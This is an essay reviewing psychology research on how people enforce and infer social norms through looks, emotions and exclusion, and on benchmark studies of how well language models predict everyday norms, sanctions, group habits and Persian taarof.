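Exclusion can affect people without words or facial expressions. Psychologists often study it with Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant plays catch with several players controlled by a program. After a while, those players stop throwing the ball to the participant. People respond to being left out even though nobody scowls or says anything unkind.

Exclusion differs from open anger in how its effect varies with the number of people involved. In the 2015 experiments, people felt more rejected with each angry reply. Heerdink and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 98 Cyberball studies in which exclusion had a slightly smaller effect with three other players than with two, though the evidence for this was weak. Perhaps each angry reply adds a separate rejection, while someone ignored by everyone is completely excluded however many people are involved.

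Cyberball is limited as evidence about norms because the excluded players haven't broken one. The game can show that exclusion hurts, but not that people work out why they were excluded. Silent exclusion in general may be poor at showing people what they did wrong. A man whose colleagues stop inviting him to lunch, for example, may never connect it with the way he talks about his ex-wife.

Exclusion is also hard to find in a transcript, because it consists of things that other people don't do. A record of every throw in a Cyberball game would reveal it. But in a transcript of a meeting, a member whom everyone ignored can look the same as one who had nothing to add.

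### Guilt, embarrassment and repair

Offenders also respond without words, and their response can end the enforcement. *The social function of the feeling and expression of guilt* describes an experiment in which players received feedback that made them feel guilty. They lowered their brows more than players in a control condition and were much more likely to touch their faces or hair, scratch themselves or laugh. In *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, the guiltier people said they felt, the guiltier observers judged them to be. Frowning and touching the neck were associated with both feeling guilty and looking guilty to others.

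The signs are not very specific to guilt, however. *The nonverbal expression of guilt in healthy adults* compared guilt with other emotions and found differences in head position, such as tilting the head down or turning it. Touching the face seemed promising at first, but follow-up comparisons did not support it. It may be a sign of general unease, which would explain why it distinguished guilty players from a control group but not guilt from other emotions.

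Embarrassment is easy to misread too. *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions*, a university textbook chapter, describes a 1995 study by the psychologist Dacher Keltner in which viewers watched a video of an embarrassed person and named the emotion in their own words. They most often called it sadness, followed by nervousness, and did not use the word embarrassment. They would probably have recognized it if they had seen what caused it, such as the person spilling wine on a host's carpet.

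Some psychologists think embarrassment and blushing are forms of appeasement. On this view, they show that the offender knows the norm and regrets breaking it, which gives other people less reason to keep punishing. Blushing could plausibly work this way because people can't do it at will, so it is harder to fake than an apology. For appeasement to work, observers have to notice the display and then become more lenient. The finding that they can recognise guilt to some extent supports only the claim that they notice it.

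### How much enforcement is nonverbal

There is no known figure for how much norm enforcement is nonverbal. A crude estimate from the Dutch diaries is about 30% of the recorded same-day responses, if all avoidance is counted as nonverbal and all confrontation and gossip as verbal. The true share could be higher or lower, because some avoidance involves words, such as a polite excuse for not coming to dinner, and the study may have missed most looks and sighs.

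The results of the Quebec experiment could change a great deal if researchers counted looks and sighs. Gossip, avoidance and rebukes together made up 27% of responses, and doing nothing made up 73%. Suppose that in a third of the cases where people chose to do nothing, they would have shown disapproval through a look or a sigh. (This fraction is invented, since the experiment provides no estimate.) Silent disapproval would then account for about 24% of all responses, nearly as much as the three punishments combined.

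Counting responses also requires deciding what counts as a single response. An angry remark usually comes with an angry face and voice, so calling the whole thing verbal would be arbitrary. A two-second frown and a year without invitations would each count once. The result probably also varies between countries, since they differ in how much they approve of gossip and avoidance.

Gossip and open rebukes are easier to record in text than a look or a step backwards, because they are already in words. But most of what people say about their neighbours at home is never recorded.

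The written record is therefore likely to be selective. If people write about breaches for the same reasons they gossip about them, the diary results suggest that text will overrepresent serious offences and complaints from people with little power, such as employees writing about their managers. Disapproving looks that work may be especially rare in text, because there is little to tell when a man sees a stranger's expression and ends his call.

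Researchers could easily fill part of this gap by adding a statement such as "I gave the offender a look" to the next diary study, but they would still miss the looks that people gave without realising it.

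## How people learn norms from others' reactions

An onlooker who sees someone else get a disapproving look has to work out what prompted it in order to learn from it. Suppose a visitor is having lunch with a family abroad and doesn't know whether it is rude to turn down a second helping. Another guest turns one down, and the hosts say nothing, but their faces harden. The visitor infers that the refusal was rude and accepts a second helping when the dish comes round.

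The visitor has inferred the judgment behind an emotion. Psychologists explain this with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate events. Anger and sadness both involve judging that something unwelcome has happened. According to *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, anger also involves judging that someone has violated a norm and that one has the power to respond, while sadness involves feeling unable to do much about it. So an angry host probably thinks the guest did something wrong, but a sad host may only be sorry that the guest didn't like the stew.

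People also use others' emotions to work out who is responsible. *Deriving meaning from others' emotions* reports three studies in which participants considered a friend's reaction to an ambiguous situation. Participants held a third person more responsible if the friend expressed anger, and held the friend more responsible if the friend expressed regret.

### A worked example

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review, calls this kind of reasoning "reverse appraisal" and writes it as Bayes' rule. An observer who sees an outcome and someone's emotional response to it can infer that person's beliefs and desires:

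P(beliefs, desires | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires).

In words, an explanation becomes more credible if it made the emotion likely and was plausible to begin with.

The visitor has a simpler question, which is whether the guest broke a rule. Suppose the visitor starts at 0.5, and that the hosts' reactions have the following probabilities. (All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.)

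| Hosts' reaction | Probability if the guest broke a rule | Probability if not | Visitor's new belief that there is a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Sad | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

For anger, the calculation is

(0.60 × 0.5) / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86.

A sad face hardly changes the visitor's mind, because the hosts are almost as likely to look sad without a rule as with one. A neutral face is more useful, since the visitor can infer from it that a rule is much less likely. On average, the reaction provides about 0.27 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question.

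A transcript of the lunch that contains only "No, thank you, I'm full" leaves the reader's estimate at 0.5. A reader could do worse by assuming that hosts who said nothing felt nothing. That reader would treat the missing faces as neutral and lower the estimate to 0.21, even if the hosts were furious.

The example overstates how much faces reveal, because people often hide their anger and observers miss some of the anger that others show. If half of the angry reactions looked neutral to the visitor, a face that looked angry would still raise the visitor's belief to 0.86. But the visitor would see fewer angry faces, and a neutral face would lower the belief only to 0.38. The average information would fall to about 0.10 bits.

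Even a clear reaction may not identify the rule. The guest may have been wrong to refuse at all, to refuse so quickly, to answer before the oldest person at the table, or to push the plate away. Suppose the visitor's initial 50% probability that the guest broke a rule is split equally among these four possibilities, and the hosts would react the same way to each. Anger then makes the visitor 86% sure that the guest broke a rule, but only about 21% sure of any particular one. To narrow it down, the visitor needs a comparison, such as a second guest who also refuses, but slowly, and gets a smile.

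### The tea ceremony

*A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess, 2015) tested how well people draw such inferences. Its 1,135 participants in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States imagined that a charitable order had invited them to a traditional tea ceremony. They saw three photographs for eight seconds each. The first two each showed a member of the order drinking tea while the others watched with neutral faces. Both drinkers held the cup the same way, for example with both hands. In the third, another member held it differently, for example with one hand, and the onlookers looked angry, sad or neutral.

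Participants then wrote down how they, or in some conditions an acquaintance, would act in order to fit in with the "group spirit". Only afterwards did they rate the onlookers' emotions and how far the onlookers saw the third drinker as breaking conventions or norms. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating of the breach was 3.82 when the onlookers looked angry, 3.17 when they looked sad and 2.24 when they looked neutral. The order matches the prediction from appraisal theory. (The neutral rating is well above zero, perhaps because the third drinker did behave differently, or because the question suggested a breach.)

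Participants found it much harder to say what the rule was. The table averages over all three reactions.

| Country | Participants | Stated the rule correctly | Average rating of the breach (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 261 | 48% | 3.13 |
| Israel | 149 | 30% | 3.35 |
| United States | 452 | 29% | 2.57 |
| Greece | 273 | 15% | 3.26 |

Most participants did not state the exact rule. The Greek participants were as convinced as the Germans that the third drinker had broken one, but stated it less than a third as often. The onlookers' expression also accounted for about 9% of the variance in ratings of the breach, but about 3% of the variance in whether people could state the rule. Part of that difference may arise because a right-or-wrong score is cruder than a rating. Still, anger seems better at showing that someone has broken a rule than at showing which rule it was.

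The scoring may understate what people learned. The researchers counted answers like "S/he will sit and look and even drink tea" as failures, but someone who wrote that may have noticed the hands and not thought them worth mentioning.

Anger can lead most people to the rule when the situation is simple enough. The original version of the experiment in which participants predicted what someone else would do comes from *Emotions as signals of normative conduct* (Hareli, Moran-Amir and colleagues, 2013). *The Use of Emotions to Infer Norms and Standards* (Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess, 2019) reports that 26 of 41 participants (63%) in that original version inferred the rule after seeing anger, compared with 29% after sadness and 26% after neutral faces. About a quarter of participants therefore worked out the rule from the drinkers' behaviour alone. Sadness barely raised that proportion, but anger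 more than doubled it, probably by drawing attention to the difference between the third drinker and the first two.

The 2015 experiment offers some support for this explanation. People in all four countries usually drink tea with one hand, so a two-handed rule stands out more. Participants stated the two-handed rule correctly 40% of the time and the one-handed rule 21% of the time. The difference was clear when onlookers looked sad or neutral but not statistically significant when they looked angry. Hareli and colleagues suggest that an angry reaction helps observers reconstruct the scene well enough to identify even an unremarkable rule. Participants also did slightly better when they imagined taking part themselves (34%) than when they predicted an acquaintance's behaviour (27%), which suggests that imagining themselves in the scene made them pay more attention.

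Participants who perceived more anger in the onlookers' faces were more likely to state the rule, even when the onlookers had posed sad or neutral expressions. German and Israeli participants rated the angry faces as angrier than Greek and American participants did. The researchers had predicted roughly this, because people tend to be worse at recognising expressions that their culture discourages. This would be like the visitor in the lunch example mistaking some of the angry faces for neutral ones.

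In Greece, people rated a norm violation as about equally likely whether onlookers looked sad or angry. Hareli and colleagues suggest that negative emotions may have a different meaning there, where people place more weight on harmony. If so, an observer who learned to tell sadness from disapproval on German faces would misjudge some Greek ones.

The differences between countries are less certain than the effect of anger, because the researchers recruited participants differently in each. The Israelis came to a laboratory, the Greeks were current and former students, the Germans found the study on a psychology department's Facebook page, and the Americans were paid online workers. The photographs also came from Israel, which may be why Israelis distinguished the three expressions best. Germans did better than Israelis at stating the rule, although both groups saw similar amounts of anger.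 Hareli and colleagues attribute this to stricter norms in Germany, but the Germans may have done better because people who follow a psychology department on Facebook are good at psychology experiments.

### What kind of rule, and how well

The emotion someone shows can help others work out which type of rule was broken. Heerdink, Koning and colleagues found in *Emotions as guardians of group norms* (2019) that both bystanders and the people targeted by the emotion infer different offences from anger than from disgust.

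In the first study, 174 Dutch participants read about Elsa, who greedily eats a shared plate of fried snacks while her friend Hanna looks on with either anger or disgust. They rated how far Elsa's behaviour broke norms of fairness (it was selfish) and purity (it was distasteful). In the version where Hanna said nothing, the average purity rating was 3.15 out of 7 after anger and 4.28 after disgust. The fairness rating hardly changed, at 5.42 and 5.18. Most participants thought Elsa was being unfair whatever Hanna's expression, so the situation influenced them far more than the emotion did.

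The pattern was similar in a study with videos of a student pouring spirits into her cola outside a classroom, and in one with a written scenario that didn't mention what the person had done. But the effects were small. Whether the reaction was anger or disgust explained less than 3% of the variation in the snack study and only 0.4% in the written scenario, where both emotions made people equally sure that the behaviour was inappropriate.

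In two of these three studies, participants saw no faces. They read the words "angrily" or "disgustedly" and drew the same kind of conclusion as those who watched an actress. This is good evidence that a written account of a reaction can support the same inference as the reaction itself, if the writer noticed the emotion and named it correctly. The reader doesn't have to do the difficult work of interpreting a face, but also can't check whether the writer got it right.

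Positive reactions also vary in how informative they are. In an experiment that Hareli, Elkabetz and Hess describe, participants watched the last throw in an invented ball game, then judged the player from the spectators' faces. If a spectator looked awed, participants thought the throw was excellent, whichever team the spectator supported. A happy spectator was good evidence only if participants knew that the spectator supported the player. But words could replace the information in the face. When the researchers added a speech bubble in which a spectator called the throw far better than any other in years, ratings with happy and neutral faces were as high as those with awed faces, or nearly so. The same words did not raise ratings when the spectator already looked awed.

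Reactions may also affect the judgments of people who already know the norm. The same chapter describes an experiment where participants judged immoral acts as less moral when a witness looked angry or disgusted rather than neutral, and polite acts as more polite when the witness smiled. So an observer who agrees more closely with witnesses doesn't necessarily understand the norm better.

### What infants do with a frightened or angry face

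Children use other people's reactions as a guide before they can ask what the rules are. When infants are unsure about something, they look to another person's emotional response, which psychologists call social referencing. The best-known demonstration is a 1985 experiment by Sorce and colleagues with the "visual cliff", an apparent drop covered by safety glass. Mothers stood on the far side and held a happy or frightened expression while their 12-month-olds crawled towards a drop that looked 30 cm deep. When the mother looked happy, 74% of the infants crossed, compared with none when she looked frightened.

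*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) gives several reasons to doubt the usual interpretation. A 30 cm drop is plainly dangerous to most 12-month-old crawlers, not ambiguous. The mothers had to hold a fixed expression without speaking, which may have upset the infants, and the study lost 40% of them. Most infants didn't look at their mothers before crossing. In the fear condition, 11 of the 17 infants went over the edge before turning back and would have fallen without the glass. The result may therefore reflect unease on the glass as well as a decision to trust the mother's face.

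Karasik and colleagues replaced the glass with a real drop of adjustable height, and an experimenter caught infants who fell. The mothers of 30 infants encouraged or discouraged them with facial expressions, voices, words and gestures. Infants who had been crawling or walking for several months followed their mothers' advice mainly when they couldn't easily judge the drop for themselves. Infants who had just begun to walk followed it inconsistently, and some walked off drops too high for them to manage.

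In an earlier experiment, experienced 18-month-old walkers likewise ignored their mothers' advice on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous. But when researchers put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, the children followed the advice on shallow slopes as well. This fits the Bayesian account, in which other people's reactions most influence someone who is unsure. Karasik and colleagues also cite evidence that mothers' voices are especially important on the visual cliff, which suggests that a face is only one part of the advice.

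Infants may look at adults for comfort rather than to learn something, and *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* describes a long-running debate about this. The cliff experiment is also about danger, and no one would disapprove of an infant for crossing. An experiment with overheard anger comes closer to norms, because in it someone reacts to another person's behaviour.

Repacholi and Meltzoff, in *Emotional Eavesdropping* (2007), had 18-month-olds watch one adult do something with an object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell, while a second adult responded angrily or neutrally. Then the second adult's face became neutral and the infants got the object. They were less likely to copy the action if the second adult had been angry and could now see them. Her earlier anger did not have this effect if she had left the room or turned her back.

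So the infants had learned something from anger aimed at someone else, and remembered it when the adult no longer looked angry. They also took her line of sight into account. But they behaved as if they had learned what would annoy this particular adult, not that pulling the toy apart was wrong. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) draw a related distinction: social referencing lets infants learn about objects, while emotional eavesdropping lets them predict how people will behave. We shouldn't distinguish such predictions too sharply from norm learning, since adults also break rules they know when nobody is watching.

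Turner and colleagues had three-year-olds get toys out of three boxes after watching four adults use one method and a fifth adult use another. The children usually copied the four, however the four reacted to the fifth. On their first attempts, they used the group's method on an average of 2.91 boxes when the group had approved of the fifth adult's method, 2.81 when it had disapproved and 2.45 when it hadn't reacted. The group's method took over three times as long as the fifth adult's.

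The adults made their disapproval obvious. They frowned, shook their heads and tutted, and one stepped forward to say, "No, that's not how you do it!" An inability to read faces therefore can't explain the children's indifference to the group's reaction.

This result is only weak evidence that disapproval matters little to young children. When the group disapproved of the fifth adult, its reaction favoured the same method as its own behaviour. When it approved, the children could reasonably have thought that both methods were fine. The group never disapproved of the method it was using itself, which would have been a fairer test of actions against reactions. There were also only 11 children in each condition, and the group's method was already so popular that disapproval of the alternative could hardly make it more popular.

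### Learning without sight, hearing or a shared language

If people who grow up without one of the usual sources of social information still understand others well, that source isn't essential. Most of the relevant research on deaf people measures their ability to reason about others' beliefs and perceptions (part of what psychologists call "theory of mind"), not their knowledge of social norms.

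The standard test of whether children understand false beliefs is a story in which someone doesn't see an object being moved. To pass, a child must say that the person will look for it in the old place. According to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, children generally pass at around four. Experiments that track where infants look suggest that this understanding develops earlier, though researchers disagree about what those results mean.

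Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never acquired a spoken or signed language. They communicated with relatives and neighbours through homesign, gestures they had developed at home. Their vision was normal, so they had spent 26 to 35 years watching how people treat each other.

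The researchers compared the homesigners with six deaf people from the first group to use Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf pupils in Managua had created together, and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling. The homesigners did as well as the others on several visual tasks. They could tell which picture a person opposite them was looking at, and how an object appeared from that person's side. But they failed false-belief tasks, even though the researchers had kept the language in them to a minimum. The other two groups did better, though some of their members also failed.

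The Spanish speakers had averaged less than half a year at school, about the same as the homesigners, so a lack of schooling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Access to a shared language is a better explanation, either because language provides the concepts or because people use it to talk about what others think. The study included only four homesigners, so it can't show how common the difficulty is.

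Research on deaf children suggests the same. Most have hearing parents who don't sign, so they may have little access to language early in life. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* cites studies in which these children were delayed in understanding false beliefs as well as in language, even on tasks with very few words. Their scores were related to their vocabulary and to their understanding of sentences like "she thinks that the cake is in the oven". *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* examined 12 deaf children who first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late. A brain region that usually responds selectively to stories about other people's thoughts was less selective in these children, much as it is in younger children.

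The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study that does not fit this pattern. Deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on tests of sarcasm, double bluff and beliefs about beliefs. The age at which they had learned to sign did not predict their scores, and the few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. However, the researchers included people who had failed the control questions and probably gave the tests in writing, so the results may partly reflect reading ability.

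These studies suggest that watching people is not enough to fully understand their beliefs, but they don't show that the same is true of learning norms. The homesigners got on well with their families, friends and neighbours and showed no signs of social impairment, which would be surprising if they didn't know the local rules. Someone can learn to take off their shoes at the door by watching others do it, without considering anyone's beliefs. Understanding false beliefs matters more when judging a breach, such as whether a guest who kept their shoes on was being rude or just didn't know the rule.

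People who have been blind from birth have never seen a frown, yet they take part in conversations, workplaces and families where others expect them to follow the usual norms. Sight therefore can't be necessary for learning most of those norms. Norms about eye contact or facial expression may be harder to learn without it, and sighted people may have to explain some that they would otherwise leave unspoken. But blind people can hear sighs and silences, so we can infer little from their experience about how much someone could learn from words alone.

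No group of people is in the same position as a language model trained only on text. Homesigners have sight but no shared language, and blind people have language as well as voices, touch and a lifetime of direct responses to their own behaviour. The results for deaf people suggest that language supplies something observation doesn't, which is encouraging for text-only training, but these people could already see what the language was about.

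A more direct study of norms could test homesigners with the tea ceremony, which requires no words until participants answer. Homesigners could answer by picking up a cup.

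## What models learn about norms from text

Complaints about a normative gap are often about what conversations with a model lack. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) argues that people shape norms through daily exchanges of words, facial expressions and gestures, and that a gap opens when they interact with a language model because the expressions and gestures are absent. This gap is in the model's input, and the model could still have learned the norms beforehand from writing, just as someone who has read enough novels may know how to behave at their first funeral.

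### What people write down and what they leave out

People constantly write about each other's behaviour. Etiquette guides and advice columns state rules outright. Someone who complains online that a brother-in-law brought his dog to a wedding describes both the breach and the family's reaction, and strangers reply with their own judgements. Leibo and colleagues point out that gossip conveys praise as well as blame in most societies.

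Fiction is especially useful because novelists explain their characters' reactions. The sentence "She put down her fork when he asked what she earned" gives the behaviour, the reaction and the link between them. A guest at the same table would have to infer that link. Training a model to predict sentences like this gives it many examples of reactions connected to their causes.

Writers mostly leave out unremarkable behaviour, such as a stranger in a lift facing the doors and saying nothing. Models can still learn the rule from text, because people do write about the man who faced the wrong way. The omission matters more for learning how much people tolerate, because when someone breaks a rule and nobody minds, there is usually no story to tell. Writing may therefore make people seem stricter than they are.

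Many local norms are also missing from training text. Everyone in an office may understand that nobody answers email after six, but the only written evidence is in private messages that developers can't collect. Norms also change after people write about them. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of remote work, which once seemed unprofessional, so a model trained mainly on text from before the Covid pandemic could repeat an outdated view.

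Implicit norms, which a community has no standard way of stating, are the hardest to find in text. "He stood too close" shows that there is a limit but not where it is. Some of these norms concern language itself. Farsi speakers can show respect by using a plural pronoun for one person, and can also show intimacy by breaking the grammatical pattern that normally goes with that pronoun. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) reports that people do this in everyday speech, though rarely. In its tests, GPT-4 used the respectful plural but did not break the pattern to signal intimacy. GPT-4 is an old model, but this kind of failure is to be expected when people say something more often than they write it.

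### Predicting the average American

The best evidence that models learn everyday norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, by Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a family dinner, to produce 555 scenarios. The participants, coincidentally also 555, were all from the United States, and each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

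The researchers then asked models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variance in the human averages (R² = 0.89), GPT-5's for 91% and Claude Sonnet 4's for 82%. The researchers also calculated how far each model's estimates and each participant's ratings typically were from the average.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded estimates |
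|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer one, because participants could only give whole numbers. It makes little difference to the result.

A bigger problem is that participants gave their own ratings rather than guessing the average, so someone who saw nothing wrong with dancing on a bus could rate it highly while knowing that most people would disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard, so each rating is an estimate of the consensus. This is reasonable, but people would probably come closer to the average if researchers asked them to predict it, and the paper recommends that test.

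We can roughly estimate from the published figures how much the comparison favours the models. The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32 points, with about 40 ratings per scenario, so individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, one person would miss the average by about 1.6 points, and the combined rating of *n* people would miss it by about 1.6/√*n*. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is what we would expect from a panel of five or six people. That is still a good result for a model with no social experience of its own, but it is less surprising than beating all 555 participants.

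The models also shared some mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did (6.1 to 7.5, against a human average of 4.57) and mumbling there as less acceptable (1.0 to 1.9, against 4.00). Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show too many romantic kisses in cinemas and too few annoyed people in nearby seats, and that "mumble" sounds bad in general, though speaking under one's breath is the polite way to talk during a film. They acknowledge that both explanations are speculative.

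Across all the scenarios, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some correlation was inevitable, because any sampling error in the human averages affects every model's measured error. But with a standard error of 0.32, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02, compared with a human average of 7.72. The other three models' ratings were within 1.2 points of that average. Those models have never waved to anyone either, so lacking that experience probably doesn't explain GPT-4.5's error.

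Several of the models' errors may come from the wording rather than from a failure to learn the norm. People rated "read in church" 6.43 on average, probably because many imagined reading hymns or scripture. GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini rated it lower, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel during the sermon. GPT-5 rated it higher than people did.

### Whether language alone is enough

Strimling and colleagues conclude that sophisticated models of social cognition can emerge from language alone. Their study can't establish this because all four models accept images, so their training must have included some. The researchers describe such models as relying entirely on text, but they say they lack detailed information about how developers trained them. Developers also adjust their assistants using human ratings. Pictures probably contributed little to a model's answer about belching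 at a job interview, but showing that they contributed nothing would require a model trained only on text.

The task was also easier than the one people face, because "Belch at a family dinner" specifies both the situation and the one behaviour that matters. A guest at a real dinner has to notice which of the many things going on breaks a norm, and whether anyone minded.

The ratings came from a single country that is heavily represented in English text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) addresses this limitation with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 150 scenarios combining 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The models underestimated how much societies differ. A model can underestimate these differences and still predict the American average very well.

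### Who reacts, and how

Someone can know that an act is inappropriate without knowing what others will do about it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues tested whether models know how others will respond. They used 450 short scenarios about American life, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. A pool of 871 raters judged how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would respond to each scenario, and how they should. The options were doing nothing, gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority, staying away, praise and celebration.

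The raters expected people to intervene less often when they knew the offender less well. Doing nothing made up 22% of the responses they predicted from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Direct confrontation made up 35%, 12.5% and 8%, respectively.

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, expected more intervention than the human raters did, mostly because they overpredicted gossip and verbal confrontation. The smaller open models did worst, overpredicting gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what people should do instead of what they would do, the models chose confrontation more and gossip less, while the raters still preferred restraint. The three leading models and one of the open ones did shift towards doing nothing when the observer was a stranger.

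The paper also reports that, as social distance increased, models became much worse at predicting whether anyone would impose a sanction. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted sanctions that were correct with the share of actual sanctions the model found. The average fell from about 0.8 for close relationships (another passage gives 0.69) to 0.48 for strangers. But F1 tends to fall as the event being predicted becomes rarer. If every response other than doing nothing counted as a sanction, a program that always predicted one would score about 0.88 for close relationships and 0.57 for strangers. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than the models' excess of gossip and confrontation.

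One of the explanations that Rai and colleagues suggest is that training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose strangers respond to 40% of breaches and ignore the other 60%, and that someone writes about one in 20 of the breaches that got a response but only one in 200 of those that people ignored. (The rates of writing are invented.) The share of written incidents that include a response is then

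(0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.005) ≈ 0.87.

A model that matched the written record perfectly would predict that strangers respond 87% of the time, more than double the true rate. Adding more text of the same kind would not correct the error.

However, the bias may have come from later training. Raters may prefer decisive answers, and safety rules may encourage models to condemn bad behaviour. The study tested only finished assistants, so it can't separate these causes. As in the Quebec experiment, the list of responses didn't include a look or a sigh, so "doing nothing" may include unspoken disapproval.

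The models also tended to predict only condemnation from observers, missing much of the shame and guilt that people close to an offender may feel. These two emotions made up about 19% of those that human raters expected in the offender's family and close friends, compared with 4% to 11% for the models. For example, a mother whose son insults a waiter may be more ashamed than angry, and may apologise to the waiter herself.

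### Picking up one group's habits

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models learn a friend group's habits from its chat, as a newcomer would have to. In one group, for example, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion or a question instead of sympathy. The model reads a conversation of 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the habit, then writes the next message without being told what the habit is.

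The benchmark has 38 invented scenarios in English. Each model wrote three replies to each scenario and passed if at least two of them followed the group's norm, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the models were told only to write the next message. In another, they were also told that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm.

| Model | Passed with ordinary instructions | Passed with a hint about norms |
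|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |

The low scores in the first column partly result from the study's design. Winiarek and colleagues kept a scenario only if an earlier Gemini model broke the norm without seeing the demonstrations. This makes sense for a test of adaptation, but it means an AI assistant's usual manner is nearly always wrong in these scenarios. The judge was also stricter than a human who checked 100 of the replies, passing 29% of them compared with the human's 38%. With only 38 scenarios, small differences between models mean little.

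The effect of the hint is harder to dismiss. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 gained 47 and 34 points, while the average for the other six models rose only from about 30% to 34%. Gemini's result needs some caution because the same model was the judge, but a second judge found much the same pattern. In development, a prompt that told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate them produced nearly perfect scores. So the necessary information was in the text and at least some models could use it, but by default they were polite and helpful in the usual way.

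This default isn't always a mistake. The demonstrations showed what members of the group did, but the conversations weren't designed to show anyone disapproving of a different reply. A sympathetic newcomer could reasonably have thought that the others were bad at sympathy. People may be quicker to see a rule in such behaviour. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that two- and three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single observation. But *LoSoNA* has no human scores, so we can't tell how many adults would have passed.

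### Politeness and emotion in other cultures

An Iranian taxi driver may end a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger is expected to insist on paying. This is *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers they want and make offers they expect others to decline. Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues say in *We Politely Insist* (2025) that Persian speakers learn it through years of immersion and social feedback rather than formal instruction. Taarof is therefore a good test of whether a model can learn from text what people learn from experience.

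TaarofBench consists of 450 role-play scenarios. The right response involves taarof in about 70% of them, and taarof would be out of place in the rest. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3-8B and Dorna, a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the response that Persian norms called for, and its judgments agreed with human ones in 94% of a sample of 50.

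With English prompts, no model got more than 42% of the taarof scenarios right, although the models scored 76% to 93% when directness was appropriate. In a smaller test with 11 people per group, native Persian speakers scored 81.8% on taarof scenarios, heritage speakers 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. An open-source classifier rated about 84% of Llama's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only about 42% of its replies to taarof scenarios met Persian expectations.

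*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) attributes the low scores to training data mostly in other languages, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models had already learned a good deal about taarof but didn't apply it in English, even though the English scenarios were explicitly set in Iran. With English prompts, Dorna did no better than the original Llama, despite Dorna's extra training on Persian text.

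Written examples also helped. Llama's score on a set of test scenarios rose from 37.2% to 57.6% when the prompt included 12 examples. Sadr and colleagues then trained it on a few hundred examples using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Its score reached 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score on their own set of scenarios. It also improved slightly on scenarios where taarof was inappropriate, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. GPT-4 wrote some of the training examples and judged the results, and the test scenarios came from the same benchmark, so the model might do less well in real conversations. Still, a few hundred written examples greatly improved its performance on a skill that people are supposed to learn through years of immersion.

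The models in this study date from 2024, and there seem to be no published taarof scores for newer ones.

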